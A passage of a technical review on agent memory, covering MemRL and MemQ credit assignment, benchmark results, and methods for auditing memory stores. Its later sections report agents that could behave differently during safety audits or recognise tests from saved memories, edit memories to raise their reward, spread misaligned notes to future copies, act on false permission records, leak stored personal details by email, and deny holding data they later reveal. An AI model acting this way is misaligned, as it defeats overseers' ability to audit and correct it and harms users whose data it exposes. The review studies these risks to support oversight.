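score = (1 − λ) × similarity + λ × utility

and puts the top 3 or 5 in the prompt. Both quantities are standardised, meaning that they give the number of standard deviations above or below the average. The weight λ was 0.5 in the main experiments, which makes similarity and utility count equally.

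Suppose two memories have passed phase A, and the agent has room for one.

| Memory | Standardised similarity | Standardised utility | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × (−1.0) = 0 |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 |

The agent chooses B, although A is more similar to the task. With λ = 0.25, A would score 0.5 and B 0.375, so the agent would choose A. Zhang and colleagues tried five values of λ and got the best results with 0.5. When the agent used similarity alone, it retrieved memories that looked relevant but did not help. Relying too much on utility made performance unstable and led the agent to use memories that did not fit the task.

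Standardising puts similarity and utility on the same scale but discards the size of the differences within each. Utilities of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, for example, standardise to the same values as utilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A trivial difference in utility can then outweigh a real difference in similarity.

After the task, the agent updates the utility of every memory that was in the prompt:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

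With a learning rate α of 0.3, a new memory's utility rises from 0 to 0.3 after one success and to 0.51 after a second. If a failure counts as −1, a failure on the next attempt lowers the utility to 0.51 + 0.3 × (−1 − 0.51) = 0.06. The language model also summarises the latest attempt, and the agent stores the summary as a new memory with a utility of 0.

MemRL gives every memory in the prompt the same reward, even if the model used only one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest dividing the credit with methods from game theory, but MemRL does not do this.

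### MemRL's results and the effect of repeated attempts

Zhang and colleagues compared MemRL with several other systems over ten rounds of the same tasks. The strongest of these was MemP, which turns past runs into step-by-step procedures and revises them by fixed rules, without learned values. The table gives cumulative success, the share of tasks an agent solved at least once in the ten rounds. It also includes the model without memory, given one attempt or ten.

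| Tasks | Language model | No memory, one attempt | No memory, ten attempts | MemP | MemRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | GPT-4o | 48.5% | 57.7% | 60.2% | 62.7% |
| Operating system | GPT-4o-mini | 67.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 80.4% |
| Database | GPT-4o-mini | 86.0% | 92.8% | 96.6% | 97.2% |
| Simulated household (ALFWorld) | GPT-5-mini | 77.7% | 92.8% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | Gemini 3 Pro | 35.7% | 52.4% | 57.0% | 60.6% |
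| Average | | 63.1% | 74.3% | 76.0% | 79.8% |

MemRL's average was 3.8 points above MemP's. Most of MemRL's improvement over a single attempt came from having ten attempts, since the model without memory reached 74.3% with ten. A version of MemRL that could learn only from its earlier attempts at the same task averaged 76.1%, so sharing experience between tasks added 3.7 points.

Sharing made no difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where the questions have little in common. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain there to the agent memorising solutions to particular questions that it sees again in later rounds. They also gave the memory that Gemini 3 Pro had built on this exam to a different model, Qwen3-235B, whose score rose from 15.0% to 53.1%. They take this as evidence that the memory contains general problem-solving patterns, but if it also contains these memorised solutions, Qwen3-235B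 may have copied them.

Freezing the memory and giving the agent new tasks is a fairer test of general learning. In this test, MemRL succeeded in an average of 79.4% of tasks on four of the benchmarks, compared with 76.6% for MemP and 70.9% without memory.

Both the scores and the gains depend on the language model. Zhang and colleagues chose a different model for each benchmark so that the tasks would be neither too hard nor too easy to learn from. When they ran ALFWorld with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, MemRL's cumulative success fell from 98.1% to 68.0%, but its lead over MemP grew from 6.2 points to 26.7.

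### MemQ: credit for memories that led to other memories

A memory that doesn't directly help solve a task can still be useful if it helps the agent write a better memory later. MemRL gives no credit for this. *MemQ* (Liao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), by a group that includes several of MemRL's developers, addresses this by recording which memories helped create which others.

MemQ models tasks as arriving independently of what the agent does, as when different users submit requests. The agent's choice of memories for one task can then affect later tasks only through the new memory the agent creates. The agent stores that memory with links to the memories it had retrieved, called the parents. These links form a provenance graph, which has no loops because a parent is always older than its child. An auditor might also use the graph as evidence.

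After a task with reward R, each retrieved memory m has an error

δ = R + γQ(m_new) − Q(m)

where m_new is the memory that the agent has just created. Its initial Q-value is the average of its parents' values. The agent uses δ to correct m, then passes the same error back through the graph. An ancestor d links further back receives the correction

α(γλ)^d · δ

In MemQ, λ controls how much credit travels back along the links, and is unrelated to the weight in MemRL's retrieval score.

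Suppose memory A explains how to read a server's error log. With A in its prompt, the agent repairs a server and writes memory B, a procedure for dealing with a full disk. A is therefore B's parent. Later, the agent retrieves B for another broken server, succeeds with a reward of 1, and writes memory C. Let A be worth 0.4 and B 0.5, so C also starts at 0.5. With γ = 0.9, λ = 0.5 and α = 0.3, the calculation is as follows:

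- The error for B is 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.95.
- B rises by 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285, to 0.785.
- A is one link back, so it rises by 0.3 × 0.45 × 0.95 = 0.128, to 0.528.

MemRL's rule would raise B to 0.65 and leave A unchanged. If the agent later retrieves C, A will be two links back and receive 0.45², or about a fifth, of the correction to C. In practice, MemQ collects these corrections over a whole round, averages them for each memory and limits the size of the change.

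A link shows only that a memory was in the prompt when the agent produced the next memory. Even if the model ignored the advice about error logs, A still gets credit for B's success. A also receives B's error regardless of A's own value, so the value of a memory that the agent already overrates can rise further.

Another consequence is that the Q-value includes the expected value of later memories, so it no longer estimates immediate reward alone. Two memories with equally helpful text can therefore have different scores, and someone reading them could not tell why.

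To choose several memories at once, MemQ treats the value of a set as the average of its members' values. This ignores interactions, such as two memories that give the same advice. Liao and colleagues prove that the resulting choice is worse than the best one by at most twice the largest error from ignoring interactions, so the guarantee is useful only if that error is small.

### MemQ's results

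Liao and colleagues tested MemQ on five benchmarks that cover programming, tool use and interactive tasks. They let each system build a memory on one set of tasks and then tested it on another. The table gives success rates on the new tasks, averaged over repeated runs.

| Benchmark | Language model | No memory | MemP | MemRL | MemQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system tasks | GPT-4o-mini | 66.9% | 71.1% | 74.4% | 74.7% |
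| LiveCodeBench (programming) | Gemma 4 E4B | 44.8% | 49.5% | 45.7% | 51.4% |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | Qwen3.5-35B | 56.7% | 61.4% | 60.1% | 62.4% |
| DSBench (data science) | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 44.0% | 44.5% | 42.5% | 47.7% |
| AutomationBench (office workflows) | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30.3% | 41.7% | 43.2% | 44.7% |
| Average | | 48.5% | 53.7% | 53.2% | 56.2% |

MemQ's average was 2.53 points higher than MemP's, the next best. On the tasks used to build the memory, MemQ's success rate in the last round was 4.23 points higher than MemRL's, and its cumulative success was 2.13 points higher. The gains were much smaller on three sets of multiple-choice questions, where MemQ led the next best system by less than one point on new questions. Liao and colleagues suggest that a procedure from an earlier task helps little when an agent only has to answer a self-contained question.

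MemRL did less well in this comparison than in Zhang and colleagues' own tests, where it beat MemP by 2.8 points on new tasks. Here it was slightly behind MemP on average, and on DSBench it did worse than the model without memory. Utility scores like MemRL's therefore do not reliably help on new tasks.

Removing parts of MemQ gives some evidence that credit for ancestors matters. With λ = 0, the agent still counts the value of the new memory but passes no correction further back. Success on new tasks fell by 8.6 points on LiveCodeBench, 4.4 on BFCL and 4.9 on DSBench. With γ = 0, which removes both the value of the new memory and the credit for ancestors, success fell by less (5.7, 2.4 and 3.7 points). Counting the new memory's value seems to help only when the agent also passes credit back. The LiveCodeBench figures are uncertain because the test has only 35 problems, each worth 2.9 points.

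On AutomationBench, Liao and colleagues compared the Q-value of the top-ranked memory at retrieval with the outcome of the task, and found a correlation of 0.64 over 480 runs. The success rate rose from 16.7% when the value was in the lowest range to 91.5% when it was between 0.7 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The values therefore predict success fairly well, but this does not show that high-value memories cause it. Any memory that the agent retrieves for easy tasks will gain a high value, because the agent usually succeeds at those tasks.

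Changing how the agent ranks memories is a more direct test. On BFCL, success on new tasks was 56.8% with similarity alone, 59.4% with Q-values alone and 63.7% with the best mixture. The values seem to improve retrieval when the agent combines them with similarity, although Liao and colleagues chose that mixture after seeing the results.

### What the convergence proofs cover

Zhang and colleagues claim that MemRL's utilities converge to the true expected rewards. Their main theorem concerns one task s and one memory m. If β is the average reward from using m on s, the expected error after t updates is

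E[Q_t] − β = (1 − α)^t (Q₀ − β)

With α = 0.3, ten updates reduce the expected error to 2.8% of its initial size. The proof assumes a frozen language model, a stable distribution of tasks, and unlimited repetitions of the same pair. The experiments satisfy the first assumption, but a deployed agent may meet new kinds of tasks and may never see the same task twice.

Even under these assumptions, only the expected value converges. The stored value keeps fluctuating, with a variance that approaches α/(2 − α) times the variance of the reward. Suppose a memory leads to success half the time, with rewards of 1 for success and −1 for failure. With α = 0.3, its stored utility will vary around the correct value of 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.42. The result of the latest task can therefore change the memory's rank considerably.

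MemRL stores one utility for each memory, not one for each pair of task and memory, so the utility tends towards an average over all the tasks for which the agent retrieves that memory. If a memory always leads to a reward of 1 on one kind of task and 0 on another, and both kinds are equally common, its utility will be about 0.5, which is too low for the first kind and too high for the second. Memento's parametric network avoids this problem because it takes both the task and the case as inputs.

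The mixture of tasks can also change, because utilities affect which memories the agent retrieves. Zhang and colleagues argue that retrieval and utilities nevertheless stabilize together. They treat learning as two alternating steps, one that improves retrieval and one that updates the utilities, and claim that each step raises a common objective. However, their objective increases with the utilities, so correcting an overestimate lowers it. They also assume that the agent samples memories from a probability distribution, whereas MemRL always takes the highest-scoring ones, and they don't account for the new memory that the agent adds after each task.

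The proof therefore does not fully support the claim that this process prevents catastrophic forgetting. The experiments show a modest improvement. On Humanity's Last Exam, an average of 4.1% of MemRL's failures in each round were on questions it had previously answered correctly, compared with 5.1% for MemP.

Liao and colleagues limit their main proof to a fixed provenance graph and updates of unrestricted size. In use, MemQ's graph grows with every round, and the agent limits the size of each update. The proof implies that, on a fixed graph, the final values do not depend on λ, so passing credit to ancestors affects only how the values reach that point. If it helps, it probably does so by making estimates useful sooner, while the agent is still adding memories.

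### When the key is the task description

These systems usually use a description of the task to search for memories, but the description often leaves out part of the state. An instruction to put a clean apple in the fridge does not include the apple's location. Two users may both report that a server will not start, when one has a full disk and the other has the wrong file permissions. The reports are aliased, so the agent has to investigate to find out which problem it faces.

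Suppose the disk is full in 60% of cases and the permissions are wrong in the rest. With rewards of 1 and 0, a memory about freeing disk space has a utility near 0.6, and one about permissions near 0.4. If the agent can retrieve only one memory, it will always choose the one about disk space. After a few commands it may discover that the disk is nearly empty, but the key still contains only the original report, so a new search would give the same result.

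Retrieving several memories reduces this problem. Neural Episodic Control averages its neighbours' values, but a language model receives the texts separately, so it can read both procedures, inspect the server and follow the one that applies. The history can guide the model's actions even though it was not used in retrieval. However, both memories then receive credit for every success, so their utilities no longer show which procedure solved which problem.

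Memento records the subtasks and tool results within each run, and its planner uses this record to revise the plan. But the search for cases still starts from the task instruction. Zhou and colleagues also save only the last step of each run in the case memory, to avoid storing the same information repeatedly. That step often includes information from earlier ones, but the agent does not keep the full sequence of observations that would show when two similar tasks began to differ.

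MemRL's lead over MemP was larger on multi-step tasks (6.2 points on both ALFWorld and the operating-system tasks) than on single-step ones (2.5 points on programming and 3.6 on academic questions). Zhang and colleagues explain that a memory may fit the instruction but fail later in the run, and that the final reward reflects this failure. The utility can therefore steer the agent away from procedures that usually fail, although it cannot identify which of several hidden situations the agent is in.

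A key can also include what the agent currently observes. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (Wu and Hu, 2026) does this with EpicStar, an agent that plays StarCraft II, where each player sees only part of what is happening. Its memory contains 4,592 moments from five games won by a simpler program. EpicStar searches the moments from the same time in the game for those with observations most similar to its current one, and has no learned utilities. A separate short-term memory holds up to four recent observations, which the language model reads when it proposes new actions.

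Against a fairly strong computer opponent, EpicStar won 30% of 40 games with GPT-4o-mini, and 17.5% when it could only repeat actions from its memory. The memory-only version lacked both the model's proposals and the recent observations, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of remembering the history. The memory search does not use the recent observations either, so if two games look the same at the same point, EpicStar retrieves the same past moments, even if its opponent is preparing a different attack out of sight.

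## What an auditor can learn from a memory store

MemRL and MemQ keep their entries as text, so anyone with a copy of the store can read it. Suppose an auditor opens one and finds two procedures for repairing a server, one about freeing disk space and one about file permissions. Reading them does not show whether the agent will find either procedure the next time a server fails, or whether the language model will follow it. An audit, meaning an examination by someone other than the agent, can therefore have three separate aims:

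- A contents audit establishes what the store holds.
- A retrieval audit establishes which entries the agent finds in a given situation.
- An influence audit establishes whether those entries change what the agent does.

A contents audit needs a copy of the store, and a retrieval audit also needs the search procedure or a log of past searches. To measure influence, the auditor has to run the agent with and without an entry, keeping everything else the same. Wayne and colleagues did something close to a contents audit when they decoded the goal's position from MERLIN's internal state. The experiment that gave Mem4Act the history of a different run tested influence.

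An agent may store a dangerous instruction and never retrieve it, or retrieve it for every task without any effect on the language model's output.

### Splitting an estimate into contributions

In Neural Episodic Control, the value estimate is a weighted sum of stored values, so an auditor can calculate exactly how much each entry contributed to it. The worked lookup with three neighbours gave an estimate of 8.14. The table lists each entry's contribution to that estimate and what the estimate would be if the auditor deleted only that entry.

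| Neighbour | Stored value | Weight | Contribution | Estimate without this entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0.739 | 7.39 | 2.86 |
| Second | 4 | 0.186 | 0.74 | 9.08 |
| Third | 0 | 0.075 | 0 | 8.79 |

Apart from rounding, the contributions add up to the estimate, and nothing else enters it. But an entry's contribution is different from the effect of deleting it, because the remaining weights grow to fill the gap. Deleting entry i changes the estimate Q by

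wᵢ / (1 − wᵢ) × (Q − vᵢ)

where wᵢ is the entry's weight and vᵢ its value. The second entry contributes 0.74, yet the estimate rises without it, because its value of 4 is below the average. The third entry contributes nothing and still holds the estimate down. In the full agent, which uses 50 neighbours, a deletion would also bring in the entry that had been 51st.

Whether deleting an entry changes the agent's choice also depends on its estimates for the other actions. If the next best action has an estimate of 6, deleting the first entry changes the choice, but deleting either of the others does not.

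An auditor cannot recover the entries from the estimates alone. Two neighbours with equal weights and values of +10 and −10 give an estimate of 0, and so do two neighbours with values of 0. The first pair is evidence that the action can turn out very well or very badly, perhaps because the encoder gives similar keys to two junctions that require different turns. The second pair suggests that the action makes no difference. The agent treats the action the same way in both cases, but an auditor who read the entries would see that the values in the first pair conflict.

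Testing the agent in other situations may expose the difference. If the weights shift to 0.9 and 0.1, the first pair gives 8 and the second still gives 0. But an auditor working from outside would have to find such situations by trial and error.

### What the contributions leave unexplained

The first neighbour supplies most of the estimate because its key is close to the current one, but the key, a list of numbers from a trained encoder, does not show which features of the screen made the two situations similar. An auditor could blank out parts of the current screen and measure which changes move the key most. The auditor often cannot compare the two original screens, because the dictionary does not keep them and the training buffer holds only recent ones. Storing the original state beside each key, as Na and colleagues do, would make that comparison possible.

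A stored value is an unreliable record of a past event because later updates can change it. Pritzel and colleagues describe the memory as append-only, but that term describes how new entries are added. An entry that holds 10 today may have held 6 when the agent wrote it, and the dictionary does not record the change. To recover the original value, an auditor would need a log of every write and every training step that changed the entry.

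Entries also disappear when the dictionary is full, so a missing record does not show that an event never happened. A deleted entry can still affect the agent, because it may have helped train the encoder and set the values of other entries. MemQ is easier to audit in this respect, because the store only grows in Liao and colleagues' formal model.

When an agent puts five memories in a language model's prompt, there is no weighted sum from which to calculate how much each one contributed to the answer. The learned scores do not help much, because MemRL gives every memory in the prompt the same reward, whether or not the model used it.

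*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes a version of MemRL for another benchmark. In this version, the prompt also includes each memory's utility, the number of times that utility has been updated, and a label marking the memory as a success or a failure. The model may rely on a memory because of its label rather than its advice. To separate these effects, an influence audit would have to change the label while keeping the text fixed, then change the text while keeping the label fixed.

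Such an audit takes many runs. Suppose the agent succeeds 75% of the time with a memory and 60% of the time without it. With 20 runs of each kind, the standard error of the difference is about 15 percentage points, so the result could easily be due to chance. With 100 runs of each kind, the standard error falls to 6.5 points. If two memories contain the same advice, deleting only one of them changes nothing, so the auditor also has to test combinations of memories. Testing every combination of five memories takes 32 conditions.

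MemQ could reduce the work this test takes, because on a small share of tasks it picks its memories at random from those similar enough to the task. An auditor could use the logs of these random picks to compare outcomes when a given memory was in the prompt with outcomes when it was eligible but left out. This avoids the bias that arises when the agent picks high-value memories for tasks it would have solved anyway. The provenance graph cannot replace this test, because its links show only which memories were in the prompt.

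Even the full text may omit something that affects the agent. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) discusses systems that save a model's internal state after it reads a text, so that it doesn't have to process the text again. In one experiment the survey describes, reusing the saved state sometimes led to a different decision than recomputing the state from the same visible text. The saved state also carried information from the context in which the system had created it.

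Another study in their survey combines a contents audit with a test of influence. A user made a claim in one session, and the researchers tested the agent in a new one. The agent sometimes recorded the claim more confidently than the user had stated it. When the researchers edited those notes, the agent relied on the claim less, which shows the notes were affecting its behaviour.

### MemAudit: the whole store and the agent's own search

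*MEMAUDIT* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a store contains and how much of that the agent's own search can retrieve. It used 50 simulated users, each with 31 hidden facts for the assistant to pick up, for a total of 1,550 targets. The targets covered skills, knowledge, past events, the user's view of themselves, and preferences about how to receive help, such as wanting blunt feedback.

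Each target had its own task, in which the user asked for ordinary help on a related subject. A separate language model read the task description and rejected or rewrote any task that gave the answer away. The assistant kept its memory through all 31 tasks for one user and started with an empty store for the next user.

After the last task, another language model tried to reconstruct each target twice, once from the whole memory store and once from only the five items that the system's search returned for a fixed query about that target. A judge scored each reconstruction from 0 to 1. Ma and colleagues tested five systems, including, for comparison, one without a memory. The scores in the table give equal weight to the five categories of target.

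| System | What it stores | Whole store | Five retrieved items |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | Nothing | 0 | – |
| Full transcript | Every turn of the conversations | 0.624 | 0.503 |
| A-Mem | Linked notes that it revises over time | 0.611 | 0.540 |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 0.613 | 0.473 |
| Mem-T | Items chosen by a trained policy | 0.130 | 0.465 |

All five systems, including the one with no memory, completed at least 99.8% of the tasks. An auditor who looked only at how well the assistant helped could not have told whether its memory store was full or empty.

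Mem-T scored only 0.130 even though it had the largest store, with an average of 471 items of about 1,000 characters each. The text did not fit into the model that was supposed to read it, so Ma and colleagues exclude this score from their comparisons. The result does show that access to the whole store is of limited use to an auditor who has no practical way to read it all.

The other three systems with a memory have almost the same whole-store scores, but their scores differ more under search. Among targets that the judge considered either recovered or revealed in conversation, the share recovered fell from 67.1% with the whole store to 50.6% with search for the full transcript, from 65.5% to 57.1% for A-Mem, and from 66.1% to 47.8% for Mem0. Of the three, the full transcript therefore scored highest with the whole store, but A-Mem scored highest with search.

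Ma and colleagues attribute most of the missing targets to the memory systems, but their whole-store figures suggest that the reader or the judges were responsible. The full transcript contains everything the user said, so if the reader missed a third of the revealed targets there, missing notes can't be the reason. A-Mem and Mem0 did nearly as well as the full transcript, so their shorter notes apparently kept almost everything that this reader could find in it.

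The labels for the causes of failure are also uncertain. In 71 of 86 cases, human reviewers agreed with the automatic judge about whether the user had revealed a target. When they checked 30 failures that the judge had attributed to memory, they confirmed that the user had revealed the target in 22.

Past events were the hardest to recover. With the whole store, the three systems scored between 0.42 and 0.45 on events and about 0.77 on preferences. With five retrieved items, A-Mem scored 0.35 on events, and the other systems with a memory scored between 0.23 and 0.30. Ma and colleagues explain that people state preferences directly and often, while an event may come up only once and its importance depends on what it led to. A note can record an event but omit its consequence.

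The retrieval scores also depend on the auditor's queries. Ma and colleagues used a fixed, fairly abstract query for each target, whereas an assistant would search with the details of its current task and might retrieve different entries. A log of the assistant's real searches would give better evidence of what it retrieves in use.

In a further test, a language model answered questions in the role of each user, with or without the five memories that a system retrieved. On the three measures most closely tied to the user's character, the average score rose from 3.39 out of 5 without memory to between 3.72 and 3.77 with it. The retrieved text as a whole therefore changed the answers, but the test did not vary individual entries, so it could not measure the influence of each one.

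### FORGETMENOT: information that users cannot see

Ma and colleagues could open every store they tested. Users of commercial agents usually see only what the company displays on a settings page. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) therefore audited five commercial agents from outside, using free accounts, in June and July 2026. They invented two people with 83 personal attributes each, from diet to medical history, and gave them unusual details that an agent would be unlikely to guess.

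The invented users mentioned these details in ordinary conversations, without asking the agent to remember them. Jarin and colleagues then deleted the chat history but left the agents' long-term memory in place. They checked the memory page, asked what the agent remembered about the user, and finally asked about each attribute separately. The table shows the share of attributes each method revealed.

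| Agent | Memory page | General question | Specific questions | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% | 80.7% |
| Gemini | 0% | 16.9% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18.1% | 34.9% | 39.8% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% | 31.3% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% | 59.0% |

On average, specific questions revealed 21.2 percentage points more than the memory page. Much of this gap comes from Gemini and Copilot, whose pages showed none of the attributes. Among the three agents whose pages showed any attributes, the average gap was 13.6 points, and for Claude it was zero. The last column is higher than the others for every agent, so no single method found everything.

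A denial was also poor evidence that the information was absent. In one example, Copilot responded to a direct question that it did not have the user's birth date, then gave the date when prompted more manipulatively. An auditor who can only ask questions can therefore confirm that an agent has a piece of information, but not that it lacks one.

Jarin and colleagues interpret the gap as hidden long-term memory. Some of it may instead come from chat history that the companies had not fully deleted. When the researchers deleted the chats and the memories and waited 48 hours, ChatGPT still gave the correct detail in 26.7% of responses to specific questions, compared with 35.0% before the memories were deleted. For Copilot, the rate barely changed, from 24.8% to 23.8%. Nobody can tell from outside which part of the system the answers came from.

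The results after deletion also varied widely. In a second set of accounts, where the users pasted in documents that contained phrases such as "remember this", deletion reduced Copilot's rate from 33.3% to 1.9%. With only two invented people, it is hard to know which result is more typical. All five agents revealed something after deletion in at least one of the tests, although Gemini and Claude revealed much less than ChatGPT and Replika.

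Jarin and colleagues also tested whether stored information influenced an agent's actions. They prompted Gemini to write and send emails that called for personal details missing from the current conversation. It sent the stored detail to an outside recipient in 31.9% of attempts, and 71% of the attributes leaked at least once. An audit of the store's contents could have shown that this information was available, but could not have predicted how often the agent would send it.

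### DeChant's four principles

These audits mainly check the memory itself. DeChant (2025), in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, argues that memory could also help people monitor the agent. Agents increasingly work where nobody can watch every step, so their supervisors will need records of what they did. An ordinary activity log could serve this purpose, but DeChant suggests that a memory could be easier to search and query. To help explain an action, the memory would have to record what the agent perceived and its goal at the time.

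He also argues that an agent's past is unusually easy to control. An agent with internet access can look up facts that its developers left out of its training, but it can't look up its own history if the only copy is in its memory. Supervisors could therefore withhold certain experiences, or add examples of behaviour they want the agent to repeat or avoid.

The same memory creates risks, including help with deception. An agent might also remember when safety audits usually happen and what they involve, and behave differently during them. DeChant proposes four principles to keep the benefits while reducing the risks:

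1. People should be able to interpret the memories, either directly, as with text or video, or through accurate summaries and answers to questions.
2. Users should be able to add and delete memories.
3. The memories should be in a format that users can isolate and detach from the rest of the system.
4. The agent should not be able to edit its memories.

DeChant wrote about agents in general and did not test particular designs. The following table applies his principles to four systems, based on how each one works.

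| System | Interpretable | Users can add and delete | Detachable | Agent cannot edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Episodic Control | Values are readable, keys are not | Yes, but a new entry needs a key from the current encoder | Yes, but the agent has no value estimates without it | No: play and training change entries, and new ones replace old ones |
| MERLIN | Only through trained decoders | Possible, but other rows may repeat the information | Partly: the recurrent state also carries information | No: the agent fills in part of each row later and can overwrite rows |
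| MemRL | Text is readable, but the utility is an average over different tasks | Yes | Yes: the language model can work without it | Partly: the text stays the same, but utilities change |
| MemQ | Text and links are readable, but the value also includes later memories | Yes, but later memories may repeat deleted material | Yes: the language model can work without it | Partly: the text stays the same, but values change |

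MemRL and MemQ come closest to being auditable, mainly because they keep text outside a frozen model. An auditor can read that text, but it may be inaccurate. In MemRL, a language model summarises each run, so an error in the summary becomes the agent's record of what happened. MemQ reduces this problem by storing the full run next to the short procedure that the model derived from it, so an auditor can compare them.

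All four systems make it easy to delete an entry but not to remove its effects. In MemQ, for example, the model may have copied advice from one memory into the next. The provenance graph at least shows an auditor which later memories to inspect.

The security survey by Lin and colleagues describes an experiment in which an agent had derived new skills from harmful old ones. Removing only the harmful originals restored little of the lost performance. Removing all the skills descended from them restored more, but not all of it.

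The fourth principle conflicts with the way these systems learn. DeChant worries that an agent whose reward depends on its own account of its work could increase that reward by changing its memory of the work. Under a strict reading, his rule would also forbid Neural Episodic Control from correcting a value estimate. A workable compromise would be to keep the record of each event fixed and store the changing scores separately, with a log of every update. MemRL already stores events and scores separately, but its published rule overwrites each old score with the new one.

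### Auditing a store that fills after deployment

Before deployment, an auditor can examine the encoder, the search procedure and the language model, but the memory store may still be empty. DeChant points out that its later contents depend on what users and other agents do, so nobody can know them in advance. The audit therefore covers only part of the system that people will eventually use.

Testing with invented memories is only partly helpful. If MemRL adds one memory per task and puts three in each prompt, there are about 167 billion possible sets of three after 10,000 tasks. The similarity threshold rules out most of these for any given task, but the auditor still doesn't know what the memories will contain. Their order can matter too. Lin and colleagues describe experiments where the order in which an agent combined its experiences affected its later behaviour, even when each experience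 was valid on its own.

Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* raises a more difficult problem. An agent's memories influence which memories it writes next, and those that its future copies find useful or persuasive are more likely to survive. The worry is that an agent with a rare tendency to pursue a harmful aim could leave notes that make the tendency more common. An auditor could build an artificial store of the right size, but it would not have gone through this long selection.

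Suppose an agent writes such a note once in 10,000 tasks. An audit of 1,000 tasks has less than a 10% chance of including one, while a deployment of a million tasks would produce about 100. If reading a note makes the agent more likely to write another, the rate will rise over time and the audit's estimate will be too low. Redwood Research describes the risk as speculative and says that clear examples do not yet exist.

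Auditors can address part of the problem by examining the store repeatedly during deployment. This is easier with MemRL and MemQ because the language model's weights do not change. An auditor can compare copies of the store from two dates to find what the agent learned in between, as long as the model and its tools stayed the same. With Neural Episodic Control, the auditor also needs a copy of the encoder from each date.

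An auditor can check whether the accumulated memories have changed the agent's behaviour by running the same test tasks with the current store and with an empty one. The auditor should use a copy of the store and discard it afterwards. Otherwise, the agent may save memories of the test and use them to recognise the next test.

Redwood Research also suggests clearing the memory from time to time, dividing it into several independent stores, and tracking how often the agent refers to each idea. Another proposal is to monitor the agent with a copy that has no access to the memories. The copy would not pick up a harmful idea from the store, but it might miss a harmful action that it lacks the information to understand. Repeated audits take staff and computing time that a company may want to spend on its next model.

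## Whether a memory store can hide a misleading internal state

Repeated audits help only if the material an auditor reads matches what drives the agent's behaviour. Here, a memory store conceals something if its contents give a reader a false belief about what the agent has done, knows or will do, whether or not there was any intent to deceive. A note may be wrong because a language model summarised a conversation badly, and an accurate note can mislead if the agent acts on a vector or score saved alongside it. An agent might also write a false record to mislead, or keep accurate records while the misleading information is in its weights or recurrent activity.

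### Records that become inaccurate without intent

The security survey by Lin and colleagues mentions agents that recorded users' claims too confidently. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reported this finding in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, using a benchmark they built called PASB. Each of its 1,600 tasks begins with a five-turn chat in which a user makes a claim. The agent then answers three questions in a new session, where it can access the first chat only through notes it chose to save. In one task, the user insists that throwing things away is never the right way to deal with a cluttered room. When the user later asks for a decluttering guide for clients, the agent tells the clients to catalogue and keep every item.

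Mao and colleagues ran the tasks with 16 models in two agent frameworks, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. They report that the saved note gave the claim more authority than the user did in 38.8% of cases, for example by recording an opinion as a background fact. In 25.0%, the note omitted that the claim came from the user. It is unclear what these are percentages of, and they may cover only some of the runs. For MiniMax-M3 in Hermes-Agent, the reported share of overstated notes is 34.1%, but the agent saved the claim in only 22.8% of runs.

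Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs when the agent had saved it and in 35.6% when it had not. Part of this gap could arise because agents save the claims they already accept. Comparing runs of the same task narrows the gap to 28.4 percentage points. As a better test of the notes' influence, Mao and colleagues changed the notes in runs with MiniMax-M3. The table shows how often later answers to questions on the claim's subject relied on the claim after two turns of correction.

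| Correction between the two sessions | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| User takes back the claim in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| User asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| Agent treats every note as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

Editing the notes worked better than taking back the claim, although about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes afterwards. An auditor who only checked whether a claim was present would have missed most of the change. But the differences are small and come from a single model. An automated judge scored the answers from 1 to 5, and scores of 3 or more counted as failures. Its scores were within one point of a human's on 88% of answers, so some answers near the threshold were probably misclassified.

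Newer models rely less on such claims. In Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8% with GPT-5.5 to 15.2% with GPT-6-Sol. But for the newest models in four families, the rate was still 2.4 times as high when the agent had saved the claim.

Errors about permissions can have more serious consequences. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) tested seven language models that kept records of what an agent was allowed to do. The tasks covered procurement, cybersecurity and finance, and no attacker was involved. In the worst case, the records contained false permissions for 45.4% of unauthorised requests. When a record contained a false permission, the models that carried out the tasks acted on it in 99.0% of trials. Safeguards on the memory reduced the problem but could also block legitimate actions.

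Value estimates can similarly mislead a reader, as the inflated values in Model-Free Episodic Control do. In MemRL, a false note can even gain value. Suppose the agent's summary wrongly records that a user approved deleting old log files. If deleting them helps the agent complete its next two repairs, the note's utility rises just as a true note's would, because the update does not check the text.

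### Vectors and scores that differ from the readable text

As a language model reads a prompt, it computes vectors for each token (a word or part of a word) and uses them to produce its answer. Many systems save this internal state for reuse. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026) tests what happens when the text changes but some of the saved vectors do not.

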